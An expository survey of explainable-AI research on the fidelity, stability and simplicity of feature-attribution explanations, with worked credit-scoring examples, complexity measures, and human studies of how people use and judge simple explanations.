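# Simplicity and stability of AI explanations: definitions, measures and the trade-off with fidelity

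## Feature attributions, fidelity, and the case for simple and stable explanations

A modern machine learning model computes its output from its inputs using a very large number of learned weights, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by reading those weights. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people explanations, meaning information about why a model produced an output. Researchers want an explanation to describe accurately what the model does, which they call fidelity or faithfulness. They usually also want it to be simple, meaning short enough to take in, and stable, meaning nearly the same for nearly identical inputs.

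Most work on these properties concerns feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. In lending, for example, a US creditor who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and these must describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) discuss such notices in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and give a toy model. Its output is the log-odds that the applicant will default, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the score, but either one alone adds nothing. A past delinquency adds 3, and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5 points above an applicant with none.

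Sharing out those 9.5 points requires a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline input, on the grounds that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. Here it is the applicant with no problems.

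### Four ways to compute an attribution

The **gradient** is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at a given input. If the four yes-or-no features may take any value between 0 and 1, and the joint penalty is 4 times the product of history and credit use, the slopes for the applicant are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. Gradients fail where the model is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Past that point the slope is zero, so the only feature gets no credit for the rise.

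**Integrated gradients**, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travels:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up exactly to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In the loan case, the slope for credit history grows from 0 to 4 along the line, so credit history gets a score of 2, as does credit use.

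**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, only needs to query the model. It makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This local surrogate is typically a linear model with few terms, and its coefficients are the attribution. On the loan model, if a copy's weight falls by a constant factor for each altered feature, history and credit use each get a coefficient between 2 and 4. The faster the weight falls, the closer the coefficients are to 4.

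**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. In its baseline form, it switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much the output changes each time, and averages over every possible order. Credit history adds 4 when it comes after credit use and nothing when it comes before. Each case makes up half of the orders, so its attribution is 2. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so in practice software estimates the average.

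| Feature | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SHAP | Fall in score if this feature alone goes back to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP agree here, but they can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley average splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They had hoped to settle such choices with axioms, and argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its class to satisfy a reasonable set. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports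 that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, then offers four new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. Someone who doesn't accept the axioms still has to choose between the methods, which is one reason to measure fidelity directly.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A list of attribution scores doesn't predict an output by itself, so the usual test is to change the input and compare the effect on the output with what the scores imply.

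Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this into a mean squared error. Let φ be the list of scores, f the model, x the input, and I a random perturbation that someone subtracts from x. Then

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The product I·φ is the change that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that occurs. Lower values of the measure are better. The formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so the scores must be slopes. Contributions, such as SHAP values, must first be divided by each feature's distance from the baseline. In the loan case all those distances are 1, so the columns of the table can be used unchanged.

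Suppose the perturbation resets one feature at a time, each with probability 1/4. The gradient correctly predicts falls of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so its infidelity is 0. SHAP is off by 2 for history and by 2 for credit use, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. Now suppose the perturbation resets all four features together. The gradient predicts a fall of 13.5 when the true fall is 9.5, so its infidelity is 16. SHAP predicts the fall exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Changing only the perturbation therefore reverses which explanation has the lower infidelity.

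The same is true beyond the toy model. Yeh and colleagues prove that several popular methods each minimise infidelity under some choice of perturbation. The gradient is optimal in the limit of tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values (once converted to slopes) are optimal under a particular weighting of feature subsets. So low infidelity is partly due to the evaluator happening to choose the same perturbations that the method uses.

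The other common formula comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. Fix a subset size, draw subsets S of that size, reset the features in S to baseline values, and take the correlation across subsets:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S reset) )

Higher correlations are better. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, so this measure checks only proportions, while infidelity also checks magnitudes. Its settings are the subset size and the baseline, which can be all zeros, the average of the training data, or learned. On the loan model with subsets of size one, the gradient scores a perfect 1 and SHAP scores −0.75. With subsets of size two, the gradient falls to −0.34 and SHAP rises to 0.45. The gradient falls because history and credit use interact, and it counts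 their penalty of 4 twice, while resetting both features together removes the penalty only once.

### Why fidelity measures disagree

Different fidelity formulas can disagree, just as two settings of one formula can. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity and two measures that language researchers use. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when only the top-ranked features are kept (less is better). Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those features are deleted (more is better). In their example, the attribution that is best by infidelity is the worst of three by both other measures. The model has four features and an output of 20. An attribution of 12, 3, 2 and 1 matches the effect of removing each feature singly, so its infidelity is 0, against 25.5 and 28 for its two rivals. Keeping only its top two features lowers the output by 19, compared with 13 and 14 for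 the rivals' top pairs. Deleting its top two lowers the output by 14, compared with 15 and 19 for the rivals' pairs.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that they define different quantities. They seem right to conclude that the disagreement isn't measurement error and that better estimation wouldn't remove it. The criteria differ because a list of scores can be interpreted in several ways, and accuracy means something different for each. A reader can take the list as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or (through its top entries) as a set of features that drives the output.

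If the bank's loan notice lists the two features with the largest SHAP scores, the applicant reads about the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either listed item. If the bank had the credit-use figure wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. That is an argument for ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone. However, this ranking fails for a model that applies a penalty when *either* of two problems is present. If an applicant has both, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the individual effects are both zero and the notice mentions neither problem, although together they account for the whole penalty. Neither rule is right for every model, and the choice has to depend on the purpose of the notice.

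Whichever formula is used, resetting features can also produce inputs that look like nothing in the training data, so a large drop in output may come from the strangeness of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated this artefact from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution. A fidelity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the perturbation, baseline and subset size used to compute it.

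### Why ask for stability and simplicity as well

Fidelity at a single point doesn't show how far from that point an explanation holds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave two arguments for wanting explanations to hold for nearby inputs too. First, an explanation that is supposed to be valid *around* a point should remain roughly constant near that point. Second, if someone wants to use the explanation for prediction, a simple model can replace the complex one nearby only if the simple model doesn't change from one input to the next.

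In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a Harvard group's synthesis of definitions from the literature, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to inputs they perceive as similar, and may act wrongly if it doesn't. For example, a loan adviser who has seen one client's notice will give the same advice to the next client with almost the same file. Yeh and colleagues add that people may distrust explanations that shift with trivial changes, and that attackers may find such explanations easier to manipulate.

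In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for small changes to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would alter the explanation of a classifier's prediction. They found a nearly indistinguishable image for which the classifier's probability fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient-based explanation looked very different. The next year Yeh and colleagues reported that averaging explanations over nearby inputs made them more stable and, in most cases, more faithful.

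Stability can't be the only aim, though. As Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but worthless. The arguments above also assume that the model behaves similarly at neighbouring inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that where it doesn't, someone debugging the model may want the explanation to include the erratic behaviour, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may not.

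Bhatt and colleagues argue for simplicity on the grounds that people can't process much information at once, so an attribution that spreads its scores over every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand, especially when there are many features. They also draw on the philosophy of science, citing Batterman and Rice's (2014) discussion of minimal models for the idea that an explanation should contain only relevant and representative features. The argument about limited attention is stronger here, since Bhatt and colleagues give the philosophical one a single sentence. It also implies that the right length depends on the reader. In an example from Subhash and colleagues, a loan applicant may have no time for a long list, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions would rather weed out false leads than miss a real one.

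Bhatt and colleagues brought the three demands together as low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity, and gave a formula for each. They measure complexity as the entropy of the scores. For stability, they also cite a philosophical argument that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains. Strictly, this argument supports a stable explanation only where the model itself is stable, and their sensitivity formula accordingly compares only inputs with the same output.

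They then scored six attribution methods. These are the results for a neural network that predicted sepsis from intensive-care records, with subsets of ten features and a baseline of zero:

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Largest change in explanation among neighbours (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.019 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.083 |
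| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.077 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.006 |

DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) is the most faithful method and the least stable, and SHAP is the reverse. This inverse relationship isn't a general rule. Integrated gradients ranks second for both faithfulness and stability, and when the baseline is the training average, DeepLIFT's faithfulness drops to 0.54, below Shapley sampling's 0.58. On a census dataset, SHAP was the most faithful method. Bhatt and colleagues optimised one criterion at a time and left the interaction between the criteria to future work. *TsSHAP* (2023), a method for explaining forecasts, reports scores for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. For one series of weekly jeans sales, explanations of a moving-average forecaster were the most faithful and most stable, while those of a naive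 forecaster were the simplest.

### The words

Papers in this literature use terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. "Sensitivity" is the most confusing term because it can mean either a fault or a virtue. Bhatt and colleagues use it for the tendency of an explanation to change when the input barely does, which is a fault. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a desirable property: if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the output differs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

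Subhash and colleagues sort nearly all the formulas they collected into four groups: robustness or sensitivity, faithfulness or fidelity, complexity or compactness, and homogeneity (whether a property such as fidelity holds equally well across groups of people). The first three are called *stability*, *fidelity* and *complexity* from here on. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. It is a property of the explanation, which can change a lot even when the model's output barely changes. Fidelity means how accurately an explanation describes the model, even if the model is wrong about the world. Complexity means how much a person must take in to use the explanation, although the formulas for it mostly measure size. The word "sensitivity" is used only in the names of particular measures.

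## How complex an explanation is, and whether simpler ones help people

The usual formulas for complexity estimate the reader's effort from the length of an explanation or the spread of its scores. Only experiments can show how well these estimates predict what people can do with an explanation, and they support a narrower claim than "simpler is better".

### Measuring the complexity of an attribution

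The attributions A = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) cover the same four features. In A, one feature dominates and the other three each contribute a little, while B is split equally between two features.

The **feature count** is the number of features with a non-zero score, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. It is crude because a score of 0.001 counts as much as a score of 0.7. Many attribution methods rarely produce an exact zero, so software often shows only the top few features, in which case the designer chooses the count.

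**Entropy**, the measure that Bhatt and colleagues use, takes the sizes of the scores into account. The first step is to turn the scores φ into shares of the total, and the second is to compute how evenly the shares are spread:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the credit, and reaches its maximum, ln d, when d features have equal credit. It is 0.94 for A and 0.69 for B. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is easier to interpret. This is about 2.6 for A and exactly 2 for B. Because the formula uses absolute values, it ignores whether a feature counts for or against the decision. Two equally strong reasons have the same entropy whether they agree or conflict, although conflicting reasons are probably harder to think about.

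The **Gini index**, which economists use to measure inequality of incomes, is higher when fewer features hold most of the credit. With the shares in ascending order, from p(1) to p(d),

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ p(k) × (d − k + ½)/d

It is 0 when all the shares are equal and 1 − 1/d when one feature has everything, which is 0.75 for four features.

| Measure | A | B | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature count (lower is simpler) | 4 | 2 | B |
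| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 0.94 | 0.69 | B |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Largest single share (higher is simpler) | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |

The last row reverses the ranking. A is simpler for someone who will remember only one reason, because a single reason in A accounts for 70% of the credit, compared with half in B. Someone who has to check every listed item has less work with B. Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity, and this example shows one way that can happen.

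All these measures use the scores alone. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose one that also uses the model. Their **effective complexity** is the number of top-ranked features that a person must know for the output to be nearly settled. Rank the features by absolute score, hold the top k at their actual values, let the rest vary, and measure the expected error ℓ in the output. Then

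k* = the smallest k for which E[ ℓ( f(x), f(top k fixed, rest varying) ) ] < ε

where ε is a tolerance that the evaluator picks.

The loan model has a joint penalty of 4 for credit history and credit use, and separate penalties of 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. Assume that any feature not held fixed is equally likely to be present or absent, that ℓ is the squared error, and that ε is 5. The gradient ranks history and credit use first and delinquency third. With those three fixed, only the inquiries can vary and the expected squared error is 3.1, so the effective complexity is 3. SHAP ranks delinquency and inquiries first. Fixing either credit history or credit use as the third feature leaves the other free to vary, so the penalty of 4 disappears half of the time. The expected squared error is then 8, so the effective complexity is 4.

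The two attributions have the same feature count and the same entropy to two decimals (1.37), and their effective complexity differs only because they rank the features differently. Effective complexity therefore partly measures fidelity, since a method that ranks features badly needs a longer list of them to keep the output within the tolerance ε. It also depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. At ε = 15, both attributions have an effective complexity of 2.

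### Rules and trees

Some explanations are sets of if-then rules or decision trees, either fitted to imitate a complex model or used as the model itself. For rule sets, Subhash and colleagues list several measures from earlier work, including the number of rules, the greatest width of a condition, and the total number of conditions, counting repeats. For trees, the common measures are the number of nodes and the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path. The two measures can differ a lot. A tree of depth 3 can have eight endpoints, so a reader answers at most three questions to follow one case but has to learn eight paths to know the whole tree.

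The number of nodes in a tree isn't meaningfully comparable with the number of coefficients in a linear model. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) makes this point and recommends decision complexity, a measure from Jo and colleagues (2023) that counts the fewest parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. This puts different kinds of model on one scale, but only measures complexity for a reader following a single case.

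Depth can also overstate how complicated a rule is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes test models that follow known decision trees with randomly chosen answers at the endpoints. By chance, some branches ended in the same answer on both sides. One tree of depth 3 was equivalent to "yes if the condition is 'Used', otherwise no". The paper therefore scores each rule by the best accuracy that any single-field rule could reach on 100 examples. This score correlated strongly with how well each agent in the study recovered the rules. The score is still a rough proxy, because two rules of different complexity can be equally easy to approximate with one field.

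### What the measures leave out

Every count depends on what counts as one item. An attribution for a photograph can score single pixels or whole regions, and grouping the pixels into regions shortens the list a thousandfold without any change in the model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat the choice of features as separate from the choice of explanation method, and ran an experiment on the first. They trained a decision tree to identify the copyists of a 12th-century Bible from ten measurements of the writing, then used LIME to explain one of its predictions with three versions of the features:

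| Features | Information kept about the input | Information kept about the prediction | LIME's fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Ranges, such as 0.33 to 0.71 in place of 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Three random features overwritten with a meaningless value | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

With the original values, LIME ranked all the features that the tree used for this class at the top. Using ranges instead discarded most of the detail in the input but little of what mattered for the prediction, and it made the explanation simpler and applicable to more cases. Overwriting features at random damaged one that mattered for this prediction, and LIME then got the direction of some effects wrong, although its fit was the best of the three. A coarser unit can therefore simplify an explanation while losing little that matters for the prediction, but a bad choice of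 unit can't be detected from the length of the list or the fit of the surrogate.

Text raises the same problem. *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that score single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. It uses BERT and BART, two small, older language models, on tasks such as checking a claim against evidence. It scores the same number of items for each type of explanation so that their entropies are comparable. Single tokens and span pairs tended to be less complex than token pairs by this measure. But a pair of spans counts as one item however many words it contains, so low entropy doesn't mean there is little to read. Single tokens were the most faithful to the model, and span pairs were the most useful for training a second model to imitate it.

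A short list also only helps someone who knows what the items mean. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of the string CIAFBINSA, which a reader who knows the CIA, FBI and NSA can remember as three items instead of nine letters. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that the items can be large if they are familiar. An entropy formula doesn't measure familiarity, so it gives the same value whether an item is "credit use" or "component 17". Similarly, a list of five internal features that researchers extract from a language model helps only if a person can tell what each one stands for.

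Finally, a list of separate scores cannot show interactions, such as the joint penalty in the loan model. A note about that penalty would make the explanation longer but easier to act on. According to *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl measure a whole model's complexity by its number of features, their separate effects and the strength of their interactions. Research on how people judge explanations also supports a broader definition. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (2020) identifies two elements in most accounts of simplicity: how few things an explanation mentions, and how consistent the relationships among them are. Feature count, entropy and the Gini index cover only the first element.

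### Experiments on speed and accuracy

Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote rule sets that supposedly described either the food preferences of aliens or the right medicines for them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't stop for long in the middle. These are their estimates of the change in response time, for correct answers only:

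| Change to the rule set | Seconds, food | Seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in place instead of defined by name | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy and grumpy", which could be called a "bad day". The number of concepts had clear effects in both settings. The effects of the number of lines and output terms passed the strict significance threshold in only one setting, and repetition had no significant effect in either. People took over 20 seconds longer with five concepts than with one, about twice the increase from two lines to ten.

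In the fourth row, people were faster with fewer, longer lines than with rules that defined a concept once and then used its name. This is surprising, and Lage and colleagues had expected such definitions to save time. The extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A designer who minimises the length of each line could therefore make the explanation slower to use.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that complexity doesn't cause mistakes. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations would slow them down rather than cause errors, and had already excluded people who struggled with the practice questions. Participants did make more errors when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

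*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did find an effect on how accurately people predict a model's output. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight facts about each one, and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

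People who saw two features and their weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, both in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, and in the second, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels. People who saw all eight features and their weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. That last comparison was not part of the study's original plan, but the result appeared in both experiments.

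### Using the model and catching its mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output didn't help people use it better. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the opaque eight-feature model, and participants would on average have done better by copying the model's price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could catch a model's mistakes by including an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The number of features didn't seem to have a strong effect.

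Two later experiments suggest why. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people and only two-feature models, some participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price when they didn't get the message, but there was no significant difference when they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, someone who wants users to catch errors should direct their attention to unusual cases rather than rely on a shorter explanation.

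Other work shows that short explanations can have drawbacks. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short or missing ones had the opposite effects. They also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommender system worked.

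These experiments probably understate how much fidelity is usually lost when an explanation is simplified. In both the alien and the apartment experiments, the explanation was the model itself, so the short versions were as accurate as the long ones. Cutting an attribution for a neural network from forty features to two normally reduces its fidelity.

### Satisfaction, and the preference for simple explanations

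People's opinions of an explanation are the easiest evidence to collect. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people rated rule sets with more lines, terms or concepts as harder to use, which matched their response times. But they earned a fixed sum, so quicker tasks also paid more per hour. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both models equally closely. In the second, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

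A deeper reason for caution about ratings is that people like simple explanations even when the facts favour a more complicated one. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both, while two other diseases would cause one symptom each. When she did not tell the students how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

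She then told 144 other students how common each disease was. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, 250 had the second disease and 220 had the third. If the second and third diseases are independent, about 73 aliens (250 × 220 / 750) have both, so the two-disease explanation is more probable, by roughly 3 to 2. Still, 61% of the students given this version chose the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as probable, 39% still chose the single disease. A separate experiment found 41% at the same odds, with 27 people per version rather than only 18. As a group, the 144 students behaved as if the single-disease explanation started out about four times as likely as the two-disease one.

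Two further results suggest that these students' preference for the simple explanation was more than a matter of taste, even though the question was about satisfaction. When Lombrozo asked for the *most likely* explanation at the 2-to-3 odds, 46% still chose the single disease. And in the experiment where students saw the aliens' test results one screen at a time, those who chose the simple explanation tended to remember the evidence less accurately. At odds of 1 to 2, they estimated on average that 19% of aliens had the single disease, while the other students estimated 8%. The true figure was just under 7%.

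When participants were told how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose the single disease at the 2-to-3 odds, compared with 61% without that information. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* likewise reports that simplicity had little or no effect on probability estimates, and suggests this was because participants had seen the joint probabilities. People seem to use simplicity as a substitute for information they lack or would have to calculate.

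People who rate explanations of an AI model are usually in that position. Suppose a bank shows customers two explanations of a refusal, one with a single reason and one with two, and asks which is better. The customers can't see whether the model used one feature or two, so a preference for the shorter explanation is weak evidence of its fidelity. The factor of four came from questions about alien diseases and shouldn't be assumed to hold for credit models. But the customers have less to go on than the students, who had the numbers they needed to check their answer. By analogy with the last experiment, an evaluator could show a measured fidelity score beside each explanation before asking for a preference.

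Correcting the ratings afterwards would be harder, because people's preference for simpler explanations varies and an evaluator can't just subtract a fixed amount. According to the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl, Friedman and Denison found a consistent preference for simpler options in seven experiments with 2,820 participants. *The Edge of Ockham’s Razor* reports that the preference weakened but didn't reverse when the mathematics favoured the more complex explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on three patterns of cause and effect. The preference was strong in one, modest in another and reversed in the third. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* cites experiments in natural settings in which more complex explanations were more satisfying,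 and others in which people preferred explanations about as complex as the event.

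## What a shorter explanation costs in fidelity

A neural network usually uses far more features than a reader can take in, and an explanation that lists five leaves out the rest. The loss of fidelity depends on how much the missing features affect the network's output and on whether the method found the best five.

### Error and the number of features

Allowing an explanation to use more features can reduce the lowest achievable fidelity error or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. Every explanation with at most four features also has at most five, so raising the limit from four to five adds candidates and removes none.

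LIME has such a limit in its objective. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The first term is the surrogate's squared error in imitating the model f on LIME's altered copies z, with each copy weighted by its closeness to x, πₓ(z). The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a tree. In principle, a designer can use the penalty to set how much fidelity an extra feature must add to be included. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to k features and to infinity beyond that, so k is just the maximum number of features. They used ten features in their simulations and six in one of their user studies.

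The additive model 4a + 3b + 2c + d shows what happens as k rises. Each feature is 0 or 1 and all combinations are equally likely, so each feature has a variance of 1/4. The surrogate's constant term can account for a missing feature's average effect but not its variation, so leaving out a feature with weight w adds w²/4 to the mean squared error. The table gives the lowest errors for this model and for the loan model, which has a joint penalty of 4 for credit history and credit use.

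| Features allowed (k) | Error, additive model | Error, loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.50 | 6.81 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the additive model, the first feature removes more than half of the error and the last removes very little. In the loan model, the surrogate still has an error of 1 when it uses all four features, because no sum of separate scores can reproduce a joint penalty.

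In practice, methods don't always find the best explanation of each size. Searching every subset of features takes too long, so LIME picks its k features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their weights. Cutting down a longer list is cruder still. The two largest SHAP scores in the loan case add up to 5.5, so a reader who sees only those two can't tell where the other 4 points come from.

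A longer explanation can also be less faithful on new cases. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) fitted decision trees to imitate classifiers that can give one item several labels. White measured fidelity by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks an item with a given label above an item without it (0.5 is chance). On a music dataset, AUC fell from 0.858 with about three features per label to 0.764 with about twenty, because the deeper trees had overfitted their training data. White's own linear surrogate improved steadily as it used more features, but White scored it on the cases it was fitted to, where overfitting doesn't show.

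### Combining several explanations into a simpler one

A designer who has several explanations of the same output can try to merge them into one with lower entropy, but simply averaging them may raise the entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of (−1, 0) and (0, 1), two attributions that each put all the credit on one feature. The average of the two, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features.

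Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose two procedures. The first starts from each explanation and moves one feature's score at a time towards the average, keeping a change only if it lowers entropy. It also does the same from the average towards each explanation, then returns the lowest-entropy point found in either direction. The second procedure finds the lowest-entropy mixture of every pair of explanations, then repeats this with the resulting mixtures. Neither procedure can return an explanation with higher entropy than the simplest one it started from.

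Bhatt and colleagues show the results for one image of a handwritten digit. The simplest single explanation, from DeepLIFT, had an entropy of 3.688, equivalent to about 40 equally important pixels. The first merging procedure lowered this to 3.575 (about 36 pixels) and the second to 3.208 (about 25). They don't give a faithfulness score for either result, so the example shows that merging can simplify an explanation, but not how merging affects faithfulness.

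There is reason to expect the second procedure to reduce fidelity. Because of the shape of the entropy formula, a mixture of two explanations can be simpler than both only if they give some feature opposite signs, so that its scores cancel. For example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.2) average to (0.8, 0). The procedure therefore simplifies explanations by dropping features whose sign they disagree on, and some of those features may have a large effect on the model's output.

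Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, score LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method on complexity, faithfulness and stability. They turn the scores into one weight per method and use the weights to merge the methods' rankings of the features. They mainly aim for a merged ranking that isn't the worst on any criterion. However, their complexity formula uses only the ranks. Without ties, every ranking of d features contains the same ranks from 1 to d, so every explanation gets the same complexity score and the aggregation can't use this criterion to favour a simpler one.

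### A faithful surrogate can select the wrong features

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, measured how a strict limit on the number of features affects an explanation's fidelity on 16 tabular datasets. For each dataset, they explained ten of a neural network's predictions using linear surrogates with at most five non-zero weights, and compared these with surrogates that could use many features. The five-feature limit raised the error from 0.090 to 0.107 on a credit approval dataset and from 0.003 to 0.018 on a cancer dataset with 1,652 features. On a medical charges dataset, the error was the same to three decimal places. These errors were measured on the samples used for fitting, which favors the longer surrogates.

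Their surrogates also had to match the model's output exactly at the input being explained. LIME doesn't require this, and its surrogates' output differed from the model's in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the difference was more than half the distance between the two classes.

Koriche and colleagues then compared the methods on two kinds of error:

- **Fidelity error** is the average squared gap between surrogate and model over the whole neighbourhood, scaled to equal the error rate when both output class labels.
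- **Relevance error** covers only the neighbours for which the surrogate gives the same output as for the explained input. For a classifier, it is the share of those neighbours that the model puts in a different class.

Suppose a bank approves an applicant but would refuse 90% of the people in her neighbourhood. A surrogate that outputs "refuse" for everyone has a fidelity error of only 0.1, although it is wrong about her. It also gives everyone the same output it gives her, so its relevance error is 0.9.

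These are some of the results on fresh samples, where "constrained" means the surrogates that had to match the model at the explained input:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, constrained | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
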